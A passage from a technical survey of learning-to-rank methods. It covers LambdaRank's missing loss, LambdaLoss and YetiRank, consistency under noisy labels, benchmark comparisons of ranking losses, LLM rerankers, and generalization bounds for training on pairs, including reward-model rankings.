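As long as the order stays the same, the NDCG weights are constant, and the lambdas are the gradient of an ordinary weighted loss, the sum of |ΔNDCG_ij| log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))). But the weights jump whenever two items change places.

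Suppose the third document's score rises to 1.5, where it ties with the second. As it passes the second, its weight against the fourth document jumps from 0.043 to 0.123, and the first document's weight against the second jumps from 0.226 to 0.307. The weighted loss rises from 0.247 to 0.310, even though NDCG rises from 0.920 to 1. Training therefore doesn't steadily reduce this loss.

No other continuous function fits the forces either. When the second and third documents are tied at 1.5, we can raise both scores slightly with the second document just ahead, then move the third just ahead and lower both scores by the same amount. The scores end where they started, so any continuous function must return to its original value. But the net force on the two documents together is −0.074 in one order and −0.083 in the other, so the changes on the way up and down don't cancel.

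### The local-optimality tests

With no loss to analyse, Donmez, Svore and Burges tested the trained models in *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank* (2009), checking whether any small change to a model's parameters would raise the ranking measure on the training data. For one query, NDCG is a step function of the model's parameters, but its average over many queries looks smooth except at very small scales.

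In the method Burges describes, the researchers first vary one parameter at a time and check that average NDCG peaks at the learned value. This could also happen at a saddle point, where NDCG falls along each parameter's axis but rises in some diagonal direction. So they also move all the parameters slightly in a random direction, check whether NDCG falls, and repeat this for many directions. If 1% of directions led upwards, the chance of missing all of them in 459 tries would be 0.99^459, or just under 1%.

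The models passed the test at this 99% confidence level for NDCG, NDCG@10, MAP and mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result). For each measure, the weight on each pair of items was the change in that measure from swapping them.

This is good evidence that LambdaRank stops where the measure has almost no slope, because otherwise about half of all random directions would increase it. It is weaker evidence against a saddle point. In a model with hundreds of parameters, NDCG could rise along one line and fall along all the others, and it would then fall in almost every random direction. The tests also can't detect a better solution far away.

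### The LambdaLoss bound

In *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a loss that LambdaRank might be minimizing. They treat the order of the list as a hidden variable. Given an order, the probability of each observed preference is the Bradley–Terry probability raised to the power |ΔNDCG_ij|. Taking the negative logarithm turns that power into the weight LambdaRank gives the pair.

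LambdaRank and LambdaMART minimize the loss with expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates the hidden variable by sorting the items by their current scores, and the second refits the model by minimizing the weighted logistic loss with that order fixed. LambdaMART adds one tree in each round instead of refitting from scratch.

Expectation–maximization never increases its loss if the refitting step also accounts for how the new scores change the probability of each order. Wang and colleagues' refitting step leaves this out, so their general convergence guarantee doesn't apply to LambdaRank. In the four-document example, the loss rises when two documents swap places.

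The framework also shows that the LambdaRank loss bounds a coarser measure than NDCG. Under NDCG, a relevant item at position k, where the discount is c_k, loses 1 − c_k of its gain. Under the coarser measure, it loses its gain times the sum of c_j − c_k over all positions j above it. At position 10, the item loses 0.71 times its gain under NDCG and 1.65 times its gain under the coarser measure.

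Wang and colleagues propose a tighter weighting, NDCG-Loss2, in which the discount part of a pair's weight is c_d − c_(d+1) when the two items are d positions apart. These terms sum to exactly 1 − c_k over all the positions above position k. In the four-document list, NDCG-Loss2 gives a weight of 0.226 to each of the three neighbouring pairs and 0.043 to the pair in positions 1 and 4, which has the largest weight under LambdaRank.

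The bound holds for the order that produced the weights but can fail once the scores change. Suppose the only relevant document is ranked third of four. The weight on its pair with the fourth document is at most 0.37 under both weightings, and only 0.07 under LambdaRank. If the fourth document moves just above it and the other two fall far below, the relevant document is second and the NDCG loss is 0.37, but the LambdaRank loss with the old weights is only about 0.07. A step that lowers the weighted loss may therefore also lower NDCG.

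A tighter bound also made overfitting easier. With LambdaMART's settings on the WEB30K search data, NDCG-Loss2 reached a training NDCG@5 of 98.7 out of 100, compared with 64.2 for LambdaMART. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture, NDCG-Loss2++, which adds five times the NDCG-Loss2 weight to the LambdaRank weight.

For NDCG@k, they dropped pairs in which both items rank below position k. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* (Jagerman, Qin and colleagues, 2022) calls this an unsound heuristic and derives replacements. Recommender systems rank thousands of items, which adds a practical problem. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) found that 99% of the weights in a top-k version of LambdaLoss were below 0.005, so a few pairs dominated training.

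In *LambdaRankIC*, Lin, Su and Yang (2026) train models to rank stocks by future return. They weight each pair by the gap between the two stocks' current positions times the gap between their true positions, and prove that the resulting loss is at least one minus Spearman's rank correlation, whatever the scores. This bound gives no reason to include the current positions, because the proof first derives a tighter bound without them, then multiplies each term by the gap between those positions, which is at least 1. The plain pairwise logistic loss, which RankNet uses, is consistent for Spearman's correlation when each label is a complete ranking. Lin and colleagues' argument that RankNet's equal weights don't match that measure can therefore only concern limited data or limited models.

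### Adding noise to the scores

YetiRank avoids the sudden jumps in the weights. *Winning The Transfer Learning Track of Yahoo!’s Learning To Rank Challenge* (Gulin, Kuralenok and Pavlov, 2011) introduced it as a boosting method with a modified gradient. It adds random noise to the current scores and sorts the items, repeating this ten times by default. Each sort gives weight only to pairs of adjacent items, and a pair's final weight is its average over the repetitions. In the four-document example, the weights would change gradually as the third document approached and passed the second.

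YetiRank, introduced in 2011, didn't specify a ranking measure. In *Which Tricks Are Important for Learning to Rank?*, Lyzhin, Ustimenko and colleagues (2022) showed that its weights correspond to a version of DCG in which an item's gain is its grade and the discount at position k is b^(k−1), for some b between 0 and 1. They then replaced the change in that measure when two items swap places with the change in any chosen measure, and called the result YetiLoss. Removing the noise from YetiLoss lowered NDCG@10 by about two points out of 100 on three datasets, while counting pairs further apart made no consistent difference. They note that the upper bound may not hold for measures other than NDCG.

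*StochasticRank* (Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova, 2020) replaces the logistic loss with the ranking measure itself, averaged over Gaussian noise in the scores, and follows the gradient of that average. Ties are common because a tree gives all the documents in a leaf the same value. If a query has one relevant and one irrelevant document and they tie, random noise puts each first half the time, for an average NDCG of 0.815. Software that breaks ties in the worst order reports 0.631. To match the worst-case value, the method shifts the noise so that the more relevant document usually loses a tie. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova proved that the smoothed measure then approaches the real one as the noise shrinks and the shift grows relative to the noise.

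The smoothed measure isn't convex, so ordinary gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum. To avoid this, StochasticRank also adds noise to the gradients and shrinks the model slightly at each step. In the long run, the probability of ending at a given set of scores is proportional to exp(−β × loss), apart from a small penalty on large scores. As β grows, this probability concentrates around the global optimum.

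Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova illustrate the difference with two queries that share documents. The first has documents A, B and C with grades 3, 2 and 1. The second has only C and A, with grades 3 and 2. The best order, A, B, C, has an average NDCG of 0.917, and StochasticRank found it. LambdaMART, LambdaLoss and three other methods reached only 0.903, the average NDCG of the order A, C, B.

LambdaRank fails here because its forces don't balance at any scores that give the best order. They balance at scores of 0 for A, −0.59 for C and −2.12 for B. Only the comparison with C pushes B up, and its weight is 0.028 because swapping second and third place changes NDCG little. The comparison with A pushes B down with a weight of 0.213.

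### Consistency with noisy labels

The papers that introduced or analysed LambdaRank, LambdaMART, LambdaLoss and YetiRank don't prove that any of these methods is consistent. The theorems about convex losses don't settle the question, because they concern a fixed loss that is convex in the scores. LambdaRank solves a convex problem at each step, but the problem changes with the order of the documents. So the theorem that no convex loss is consistent for AP or ERR doesn't show that LambdaRank with AP or ERR weights is inconsistent, and the consistency proofs for convex NDCG losses don't apply to LambdaRank with NDCG weights.

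StochasticRank has the strongest guarantee of these methods. It converges to the best value of the measure that its trees can reach on the training data, and the gap between its performance on training and new queries shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training queries. If the trees can represent the best scoring function, this guarantee is close to consistency. But the bound on the gap contains a factor that grows exponentially with β, and β has to be large for the method to find the optimum, so the method may need an unrealistic amount of data.

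A small change to the news tags example gives a counterexample for LambdaRank. Suppose 34% of editors choose "business" only, 20% "sport" only, 20% both "sport" and "football", and 26% none of the three. The expected normalized gains are 0.340 for "business", 0.323 for "sport" and 0.123 for "football", so "business" belongs first under NDCG.

LambdaRank's average forces balance at scores of 0.11 for "sport", 0 for "business" and −2.13 for "football", which wrongly places "sport" above "business". As with the pairwise logistic loss, "sport" gains from never losing a comparison with "football". NDCG-Loss2 produces the same wrong order, with scores of 0.04, 0 and −1.21. This order lowers expected NDCG by only 0.006, but more data would not correct it. Softmax cross-entropy on the normalized gains, a convex loss that ignores the current order, gives "business" −1.08 and "sport" −1.13, which is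 the correct order.

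## Which losses rank best in experiments?

No loss ranks best in every experiment, and the best one can change with the model. With the same model, the best and worst losses differ by between half a point and five points of NDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Squared error on single documents, one of the simplest losses, often performs nearly as well as the best.

Most of the evidence comes from three public sets of web search data. Human judges graded the documents from 0 to 4, and the model receives only numbers that describe each document and query, such as text-match scores and click counts. The sets differ most in the number of documents per query, with about 24 in Yahoo's, about 120 in Microsoft's Web30K, and more than 300 in Istella.

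### The Yahoo challenge and a count of wins

Yahoo released its data for the 2010 challenge, which scored entries by ERR. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, compared the winner with baselines of their own:

| Method | Training loss | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| One text-matching feature | None | 0.4285 |
| Linear Ranking SVM | Hinge, on pairs | 0.4368 |
| Boosted regression trees | Squared error, on single documents | 0.4620 |
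| Winning entry | 12 models combined, 8 of them LambdaMART | 0.4686 |

The trees beat the linear model by 0.025, although their loss ignores pairs. The winner beat the trees by only 0.007, and part of that may come from combining 12 models. Chapelle and Chang's p-values for the top five entries imply a standard error of about 0.0007 for the difference between two of them, so the winner's lead over the trees is probably real. The first two entries are only 0.0008 apart, which is too close to distinguish them.

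Similar averages hid different rankings. Picking the best of the top ten entries separately for each query would have raised ERR to 0.497.

Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015), in *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*, collected published scores on 20 datasets and counted how often each method beat the others scored on the same data. ListNet won 50% of its comparisons, and LRUF won 98%. This is weak evidence about losses, because the methods also differ in their models and tuning. LRUF's scores also came from a single study on three small datasets. Chapelle and Chang report that the datasets in the collection these came from have 50 to 106 queries, too few to show a significant difference between algorithms. They also cite a method that beat squared error by 15.8% in NDCG@10 on data of this kind but only matched it on a company's own search data.

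### One network, several losses

Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?*, trained an ordinary feed-forward network with eight losses and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, did a similar comparison with a small transformer, which looks at all of a query's documents before scoring them. The table shows NDCG@10 for the losses that both studies cover:

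| Loss | Feed-forward, Web30K | Feed-forward, Istella | Transformer, Web30K | Transformer, Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 48.47 | 69.51 | 52.46 | 70.76 |
| RankNet | 48.98 | 71.81 | 51.82 | 70.37 |
| LambdaRank | 48.85 | 70.88 | **53.47** | **71.09** |
| Softmax cross-entropy | **50.35** | **72.49** | 52.80 | 70.70 |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.49 | 70.76 | 50.90 | 67.94 |

ApproxNDCG replaces each document's position in the NDCG formula with a smooth function of the scores. The pointwise loss is logistic in the first study and squared error in the second. Qin and colleagues use the grades themselves as softmax targets, while Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski use ListNet's exponentials.

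Qin and colleagues concluded that listwise losses are better than pointwise and pairwise ones, and chose softmax for the rest of their work. The transformer results don't support this as a general rule, because LambdaRank scores highest there and squared error is within 0.4 points of softmax on both datasets.

The pointwise loss in the first study may also have been at a disadvantage. Qin and colleagues write it as log(1 + exp(s)) − y·s for a document with grade y and score s. When y is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary logistic regression loss. When y is 2 or more, the loss falls without limit as the score rises, so it has no minimum and doesn't give grades 2 and 4 different target scores. The squared error in the transformer study doesn't have this problem.

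The settings of a loss can matter as much as the choice of loss. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also trained LambdaRank and RankNet with cutoffs at the top 5 or 10 documents. On Web30K, LambdaRank scored 50.10 with a cutoff of 5 and 53.47 with no cutoff. RankNet did best with a cutoff of 10, scoring 52.69.

Neither table shows how much scores vary between training runs, so gaps of a few tenths mean little. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also tuned the smoothness settings of their own loss, NeuralNDCG, and of ApproxNDCG on the test set. Even with that advantage, NeuralNDCG's best versions only tied with LambdaRank.

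Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In Web30K, 982 of the 31,531 queries have no relevant document, which leaves their NDCG undefined. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski count these queries as 1, and others leave them out. If the test set has the same share of them, counting them as 1 is enough on its own to raise a score of 0.500 to 0.516.

### Changing the loss in boosted trees

*An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) has the best control for random variation. Bruch trained the same kind of boosted trees with three losses on 100 random splits of the Web30K and Yahoo data. Bruch's own loss ranked best on both datasets, followed by LambdaMART and then ListNet, and every difference was significant at the 1% level. Bruch's loss reached an NDCG@10 of 50.27 on Web30K and 77.84 on Yahoo.

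Bruch's loss is ListNet with different targets. Each document's target is proportional to 2^l − γ, where l is its grade and γ is a random number between 0 and 1, redrawn at every boosting step. Bruch proved that the loss is an upper bound on a transformed version of the NDCG error.

Consistency doesn't explain the win over ListNet. Bruch claims consistency for graded data on the assumption that no query appears twice with different labels. Under that assumption, ListNet also puts higher grades first, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. With noisy labels, either loss can give the wrong order for NDCG, because neither divides the gains by the best possible DCG.

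Lyzhin and colleagues compared five training methods in one tree library, CatBoost, and tuned each with 100 trials. They added the LambdaMART version from another library, LightGBM. NDCG@10 on three of their six datasets was:

| Method | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 52.19 | 79.10 | 69.66 |
| LambdaMART | 50.93 | 78.63 | 69.83 |
| StochasticRank | 51.63 | 78.98 | 68.46 |
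| YetiRank | **52.31** | **79.19** | **73.02** |
| YetiLoss with NDCG weights | 51.90 | 78.67 | 71.60 |
| LambdaMART in LightGBM | 52.21 | 78.88 | 72.89 |

Squared error is about 0.1 points behind the best method on Web30K and Yahoo, but 3.4 points behind on Istella. StochasticRank has the strongest theoretical guarantee of these methods but comes last on Istella. Lyzhin and colleagues conclude that rebuilding a convex loss at each step usually works better than directly optimizing a smoothed, non-convex measure.

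The choice of loss made more difference for MAP. YetiLoss with MAP weights had the best MAP on all six datasets, with 64.03 on Web30K against 63.51 for squared error and 58.58 for LambdaMART with MAP weights. Adapting to the current order did not guarantee a high MAP, even though no fixed convex loss is consistent for AP. YetiLoss and LambdaMART both adapt, but LambdaMART had the second-highest MAP on three datasets and the lowest on the other three, including Web30K. Part of YetiLoss's lead comes from the noise it adds to the scores, since removing the noise lowered MAP by 1.3 points on the smaller Web10K dataset.

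### How much the other choices matter

The next table sets the effect of the loss beside the effect of other decisions, as the gap in NDCG@10 between the worst and the best option:

| What changes | Source | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, in a feed-forward network | Qin and colleagues | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Loss and cutoff, in a transformer | Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Loss, in CatBoost trees | Lyzhin and colleagues | 1.4 | 4.6 |
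| Taking logarithms of the features | Qin and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| YetiRank with default or tuned settings | Lyzhin and colleagues | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| LambdaMART in RankLib or LightGBM | Qin and colleagues | 5.0 | 10.2 |

The largest gap is between two implementations of the same method, RankLib and LightGBM. Qin and colleagues found that many papers on neural ranking had compared their models with RankLib, the weaker of the two, and claimed the best results. All the earlier neural models they tested did clearly worse than LightGBM. Their own network, which used scaled features, attention across the list, added noise and an average of several copies, scored 53.73 on Web30K against LightGBM's 51.48, and roughly tied with it on the other two datasets.

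The number of labels can affect ranking quality much more than the choice of loss. *Generative Pre-trained Ranking Model with Over-parameterization at Web-Scale (Extended Abstract)* (2024) reports results on a commercial search dataset with 5% to 20% of the labels. Squared error beat RankNet by 0.4 to 0.5 points of NDCG@10 at every percentage, while going from 5% to 20% of the labels added about 11 points with either loss.

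Other training signals can also help when labels are few or coarse. *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* reports that deep models can beat boosted trees when labels are scarce if they first train on unlabelled data, which search companies have plenty of. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes a network that learns from another model's scores and reports the best results among neural rankers on the three public datasets.

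### Rerankers built on language models

Language-model rerankers read the text of the query and the documents instead of numeric features. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) classifies them as pointwise, pairwise or listwise by how many documents the model reads at once, not by its training loss. RankT5, for example, reads and scores one document at a time but was fine-tuned with ranking losses.

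Other rerankers write out the whole ranked list. RankVicuna and RankZephyr learned to do this by next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model. *Autoregressive Ranking* (2026) criticizes this method because the loss is computed on tokens and doesn't account for rank.

The theory of ListMLE makes the criticism more precise. If every document has a one-token label, the probability of the written list is the product of the probabilities of each choice from the top down, as in the Plackett–Luce model. Next-token training is then ListMLE with scores that can change after each choice. This loss gives the choice for tenth place the same weight as the choice for first, while NDCG gives higher positions more weight. In the transformer comparison above, ordinary ListMLE scored 1.0 point below ListNet on Web30K and 4.5 points below on Istella. Language models may not show the same gap,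 since they can revise their scores as they write.

Some developers combine losses. *MagicSelector* (2026), a system that chooses tools for an AI agent, first trains its reranker with the logistic loss on single query–tool pairs, to get stable scores. It then trains with softmax cross-entropy over the candidate list, because retrieval depends on the candidates' relative order. If each query has exactly one correct tool, both losses are lowest when the scores sort the tools by their probability of being correct, so the second stage can help only because data and models are limited.

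Results from numeric features may not carry over to these rerankers, as Lyzhin and colleagues say of their own findings. Qin and colleagues note that softmax works better than LambdaRank in their networks, while earlier work found softmax worse than LambdaMART in tree models.

### Does the theory predict the winners?

Consistency predicts little about how well a loss performs on the search benchmarks. None of the convex losses compared above uses exactly the weights that consistency for NDCG requires. The closest is Chapelle and Chang's regression baseline, whose targets are proportional to the gains, as DCG requires.

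The benchmarks also leave out most of the noise that makes losses inconsistent. In the Yahoo data, each query–document pair has one editor's grade, which is reused when the query appears more than once. Without noise, squared error, RankNet and ListNet would all put higher grades first, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Noise remains only because the model uses features instead of the documents, and documents with similar features can have different grades.

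Recommendation data offer a better test, since users with the same history choose different items. On a recommendation task, Pu and colleagues found that the consistency and convergence speed of softmax and related losses matched their measured performance. The squared loss they derived from softmax, which is also consistent for DCG, ranked as well as softmax or better. *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) instead credits softmax's success to its bound on NDCG, and attributes the slightly worse results of an approximation to a looser bound. Both explanations predict that softmax ranks well, so its success alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

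Researchers have several explanations for why inconsistent losses do well on search data, and they have tested them to different degrees.

Bruch tested how losses respond to increasing noise by replacing a share of the training grades with random ones in one experiment, and by training on simulated clicks in another, with users clicking irrelevant documents at least 5% of the time. LambdaMART's NDCG fell faster than that of Bruch's loss in both. Noise therefore does widen the gaps between losses, which fits the idea that they are small on benchmarks because benchmark noise is mild. The experiments don't isolate consistency, though, since both losses can give the wrong order when labels are noisy. Bruch attributes the difference to overfitting. Under Bruch's loss, the total size of the gradients on a query's documents never exceeds 2, while the bound for LambdaMART grows with the square of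 the list length.

Chapelle and Chang suggested that the loss matters most when the model is too simple to fit the data, because the loss then determines which errors the model makes. They did not test this, but later results partly support it. Bruch's loss beat LambdaMART by a wider margin when the models had few trees, and Duchi and colleagues' linear loss performed best on MovieLens with a linear model. However, with the same flexible trees, squared error nearly tied on Web30K and Yahoo but trailed by 3.4 points on Istella.

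**Small effect of the errors.** This explanation rests on calculations. In the news tags example, LambdaRank's wrong order lowers expected NDCG by 0.006, or 0.6 points on the scale used here, which is less than the effect of tuning. The effect on real search data is unknown, because measuring it would take many independent grades for each document and the Yahoo data have only one.

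## How much do many pairs from few items teach?

A set of 1,000 labelled items contains 499,500 pairs, but they provide far less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Each item appears in 999 pairs, so one wrong label can affect all of them. Consistency results, such as Gao and Zhou's for AUC, assume unlimited data, where this overlap doesn't matter. With limited data, the overlap affects how well the error on the training pairs predicts the error on new items.

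### The average over all pairs

Suppose we draw n items independently from one population and rank them with a fixed scoring function. Let q(i, j) be 1 if the function puts items i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The share of misordered pairs is

U = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} q(i, j)

An average of a symmetric function over all pairs of independent draws, like this one, is called a U-statistic. Here, its expected value is the probability of misordering two new items. According to *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026), no other unbiased estimate of that probability has a lower variance.

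The usual error bounds need independent terms, which these are not. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, use a device of Hoeffding's from 1963 to get around this:

1. Shuffle the items and pair the first with item n/2 + 1, the second with item n/2 + 2, and so on. These n/2 pairs share no items, so they are independent.
2. Average the result over all possible shuffles. Every pair appears equally often, so this average is exactly U.
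3. The standard bound for independent terms works by bounding the average of an exponential. Exponentials are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the bound for one shuffle also holds for the average over shuffles.

The probability that U differs from its expected value by more than t is therefore at most 2 exp(−2⌊n/2⌋t²), where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For 1,000 items, U is within 0.061 of the true error with at least 95% probability. If all 499,500 pairs were independent, the margin would be 0.002.

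The bound covers the worst case, and the actual margin is usually smaller. Suppose a scoring function gives 80% of items scores in exactly the order of their labels and gives the other 20% random scores from the same range. It misorders 12.7% of pairs on average. Working out the variance of several estimates gives these margins:

| Pairs used | Margin (95%), in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 500 pairs that share no items | 2.9 |
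| 10,000 random pairs from 1,000 items | 2.1 |
| All 499,500 pairs from 1,000 items | 1.9 |
| 499,500 independent pairs, from 999,000 items | 0.09 |

All the pairs together are as informative as about 1,100 independent ones, because U behaves almost like an average over items. Some items are misordered with most partners and others with few, and nearly all of the variation in U comes from how many hard items the sample contains. More pairs from the same items can't reduce that variation.

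A small random sample of pairs is therefore nearly as good as the full set. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) cites a 2016 result that training on a number of random pairs proportional to n gives the same 1/√n learning rate as training on all pairs.

### Bounds for a trained model

These margins don't apply to a scoring function trained on the same items, because training favours functions that happen to fit those items. Theorists instead bound the largest gap between training error and true error over all functions in the class. Clémençon and colleagues show that if a ranking rule misorders the fewest training pairs in its class, its error exceeds the best in the class by at most a multiple of √(V/n), plus a term that allows for an unlucky sample. Here n is the number of items and V is the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its rules can produce. For 1,000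 items and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.22, so the guarantee is weak. The guarantee would be the same if training used only n/2 disjoint pairs.

Using all the pairs helps under a condition on the noise. When items are either relevant or not, Clémençon and colleagues require the average of |η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α) over random items X′ to stay below a constant for every item x, where η is the probability of relevance and α is between 0 and 1. The bound is then the error of the best rule in the class, now doubled, plus a term that shrinks like (V log n / n)^(1/(2−α)). If the probabilities of relevance are spread out, with no large groups of items sharing the same value, any α below 1 works and the rate is almost 1/n. With disjoint pairs, the same argument would require the probabilities of any two different items to differ by some fixed amount, which is much harder to satisfy.

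For AUC, the number of items in the smaller class matters most. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, start from the fact that replacing one of m relevant items changes the AUC by at most 1/m, and replacing one of n irrelevant items changes it by at most 1/n. For a fixed scoring function, the probability that the measured AUC is off by ε or more is then at most

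2 exp(−2mnε² / (m + n))

With 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant items, the 95% margin is 0.086. With 10 relevant and 990 irrelevant items, it is 0.43, and adding another 99,000 irrelevant items leaves it at 0.43. The result assumes only that the items are drawn independently. For a trained function, the bound has weaker constants and is multiplied by the number of different patterns of wins, ties and losses that the function class can produce between relevant and irrelevant items.

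The real uncertainty may be much smaller. If the true AUC is 0.9 and there are 10 relevant and 990 irrelevant items, the formulas that Agarwal and colleagues quote put the standard deviation between 0.003 and 0.095, depending on the distribution of scores. They suggest estimating the standard deviation from the data.

Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, reach a similar conclusion by colouring a graph. Each pair is a node, and an edge joins two pairs that share an item. Pairs of the same colour share no items, so they are independent. Colouring this graph is the same problem as scheduling a chess tournament in rounds, with no one playing twice in a round. If 1,000 players all meet each other, the tournament needs 999 rounds of 500 games, so the effective sample size is 500, which is Hoeffding's n/2 again. If 10 relevant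 items each meet 990 irrelevant ones, it needs 990 rounds of 10 games, so the effective sample size is 10.

This method has the advantage of converting bounds for ordinary classification into bounds for pairs, with the number of games per round replacing the number of examples. Usunier and colleagues used it to derive a bound, computable from the training data, for ranking with support vector machines. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) surveys later work on data with this kind of dependence.

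Another approach, algorithmic stability, measures how much the trained model changes when one training item is replaced. Replacing one of n items changes n − 1 pairs, or 2/n of the total, so the model changes little if training penalizes complex models strongly enough. This analysis doesn't require measuring the size of the whole class of models. Usunier and colleagues report that Agarwal and Niyogi used stability to prove guarantees for bipartite ranking, with a rate governed by 1/m + 1/n, which is at most twice the 1/min(m, n) from colouring. More recent work, such as *Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning* (2025), applies stability to particular training algorithms.

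### Neural networks

Recent bounds for neural networks mostly avoid the overlap between pairs by assuming that each comparison is a new, independent draw. Wills and colleagues bound the excess logistic loss of a network trained on n such comparisons by the sum of four terms:

- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows;
- a term for preferences that fit no set of scores;
- a complexity term, which can increase as the network grows;
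- a confidence term, 2M√(log(2/α)/(2n)), where α is the allowed probability of failure and M = log(1 + e^(2B)) if scores lie between −B and B.

The second term depends on how far the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A is from zero. The corresponding score differences always sum to zero. In the earlier example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the log-odds sum to 0.405. This makes the term 0.0023 per comparison, close to the exact gap of 0.0022.

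The confidence term is much larger in practice. With 100,000 comparisons and scores between −2 and 2, it is 0.035 at 95% confidence. Converting excess loss into excess error involves a square root, so this term alone allows the network to pick the preferred response 26 percentage points less often than the best possible predictor.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost by choosing the response that the trained model scores highest. The bound assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between true rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward is a smooth function of d input features. If d is 10 and the reward has a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives), halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons. If the best response almost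 always wins by a clear margin, halving the bound takes only 128 times as many. The inputs of language models have far more than 10 dimensions, so these rates can't explain why reward models learn from realistic amounts of data, but they suggest that clear preferences are much more informative than ambiguous ones.

The bound for a reward model in *VRM* (2026) also assumes independent comparisons. *Generalization analysis with deep ReLU networks for metric and similarity learning* (Zhou, Wang and Zhou, 2024) derives explicit rates for deep networks trained on pairs, but the task there is to judge whether two items are alike, not which is better.

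### Cutting one ranking into pairs

The independence assumption often fails for reward models, because annotators may rank several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine responses. If the developer shuffles these pairs into the training data as separate examples, each response appears in eight updates during one pass. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that this made the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, overfit within a single pass. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update, which improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model scores each of the nine responses once instead of scoring both responses in all 36 pairs.

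This stops the overfitting but doesn't make the pairs independent. In the simplest case, where rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model (which ListMLE uses) and all K responses are equally good, the pairs from one ranking together determine the scores as precisely as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent comparisons. The 36 pairs from nine responses are equivalent to 10.8 comparisons, and the six pairs from four responses to 3.6. The pairs also share one prompt, so a model learns less from them about other prompts than it would from comparisons spread over many prompts.

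*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses disjoint pairs to get independent comparisons. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the results for A against B and for C against D are independent, but nine responses give only four disjoint pairs.

Another option, used by ListMLE, is to maximize the likelihood of the whole ranking, often called the K-wise likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, for rewards linear in known features, this method and cutting rankings into pairs both converge under the Plackett–Luce model, and that the K-wise method is more efficient with large samples. The gain is modest. When the responses are equally good, training on pairs needs about 6% more rankings to match the K-wise method for K = 4 and 14% more for K = 9. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also proves comparable error bounds for the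 K-wise method and for cutting full rankings into pairs.

### Which pairs to keep

Leaving out some pairs can bias the scores, even with unlimited data. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using all pairs is consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, meaning that the estimated scores converge to the true ones. Using only pairs of neighbours in the ranking is consistent only if all items are equally good. Their estimator solves a set of linear equations, but using only neighbouring pairs also biases the scores found by minimizing the logistic loss.

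Suppose three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so that A beats C 80% of the time. The most common ranking is A, B, C, in which A and C aren't neighbours, so this win for A is left out. The opposite ranking, C, B, A, also leaves out a comparison between A and C, but it is eight times rarer. The remaining data therefore understate A's advantage over C, with odds of 2.75 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Minimizing the logistic loss on different sets of pairs gives:

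| Pairs used | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Best response against each of the others | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Neighbours only | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Each of the others against the worst response | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

The first two rows are the true scores. All four rows have the correct order, but the last two predict the wrong win rates, with A beating C 74% and 85% of the time.

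The last row is the case where annotators mark only the worst response. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) notes that giving equal weight to every pair implied by such partial rankings leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Marking only the best response does not cause this bias, because the Plackett–Luce model generates a ranking from the top down.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested their estimators on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Using all pairs gave better estimates than using only adjacent pairs, and maximizing the K-wise likelihood gave the best estimates of the three. However, they treated the K-wise estimate from the full dataset as the truth, which favours that method, and the Plackett–Luce model fits the sushi data poorly.

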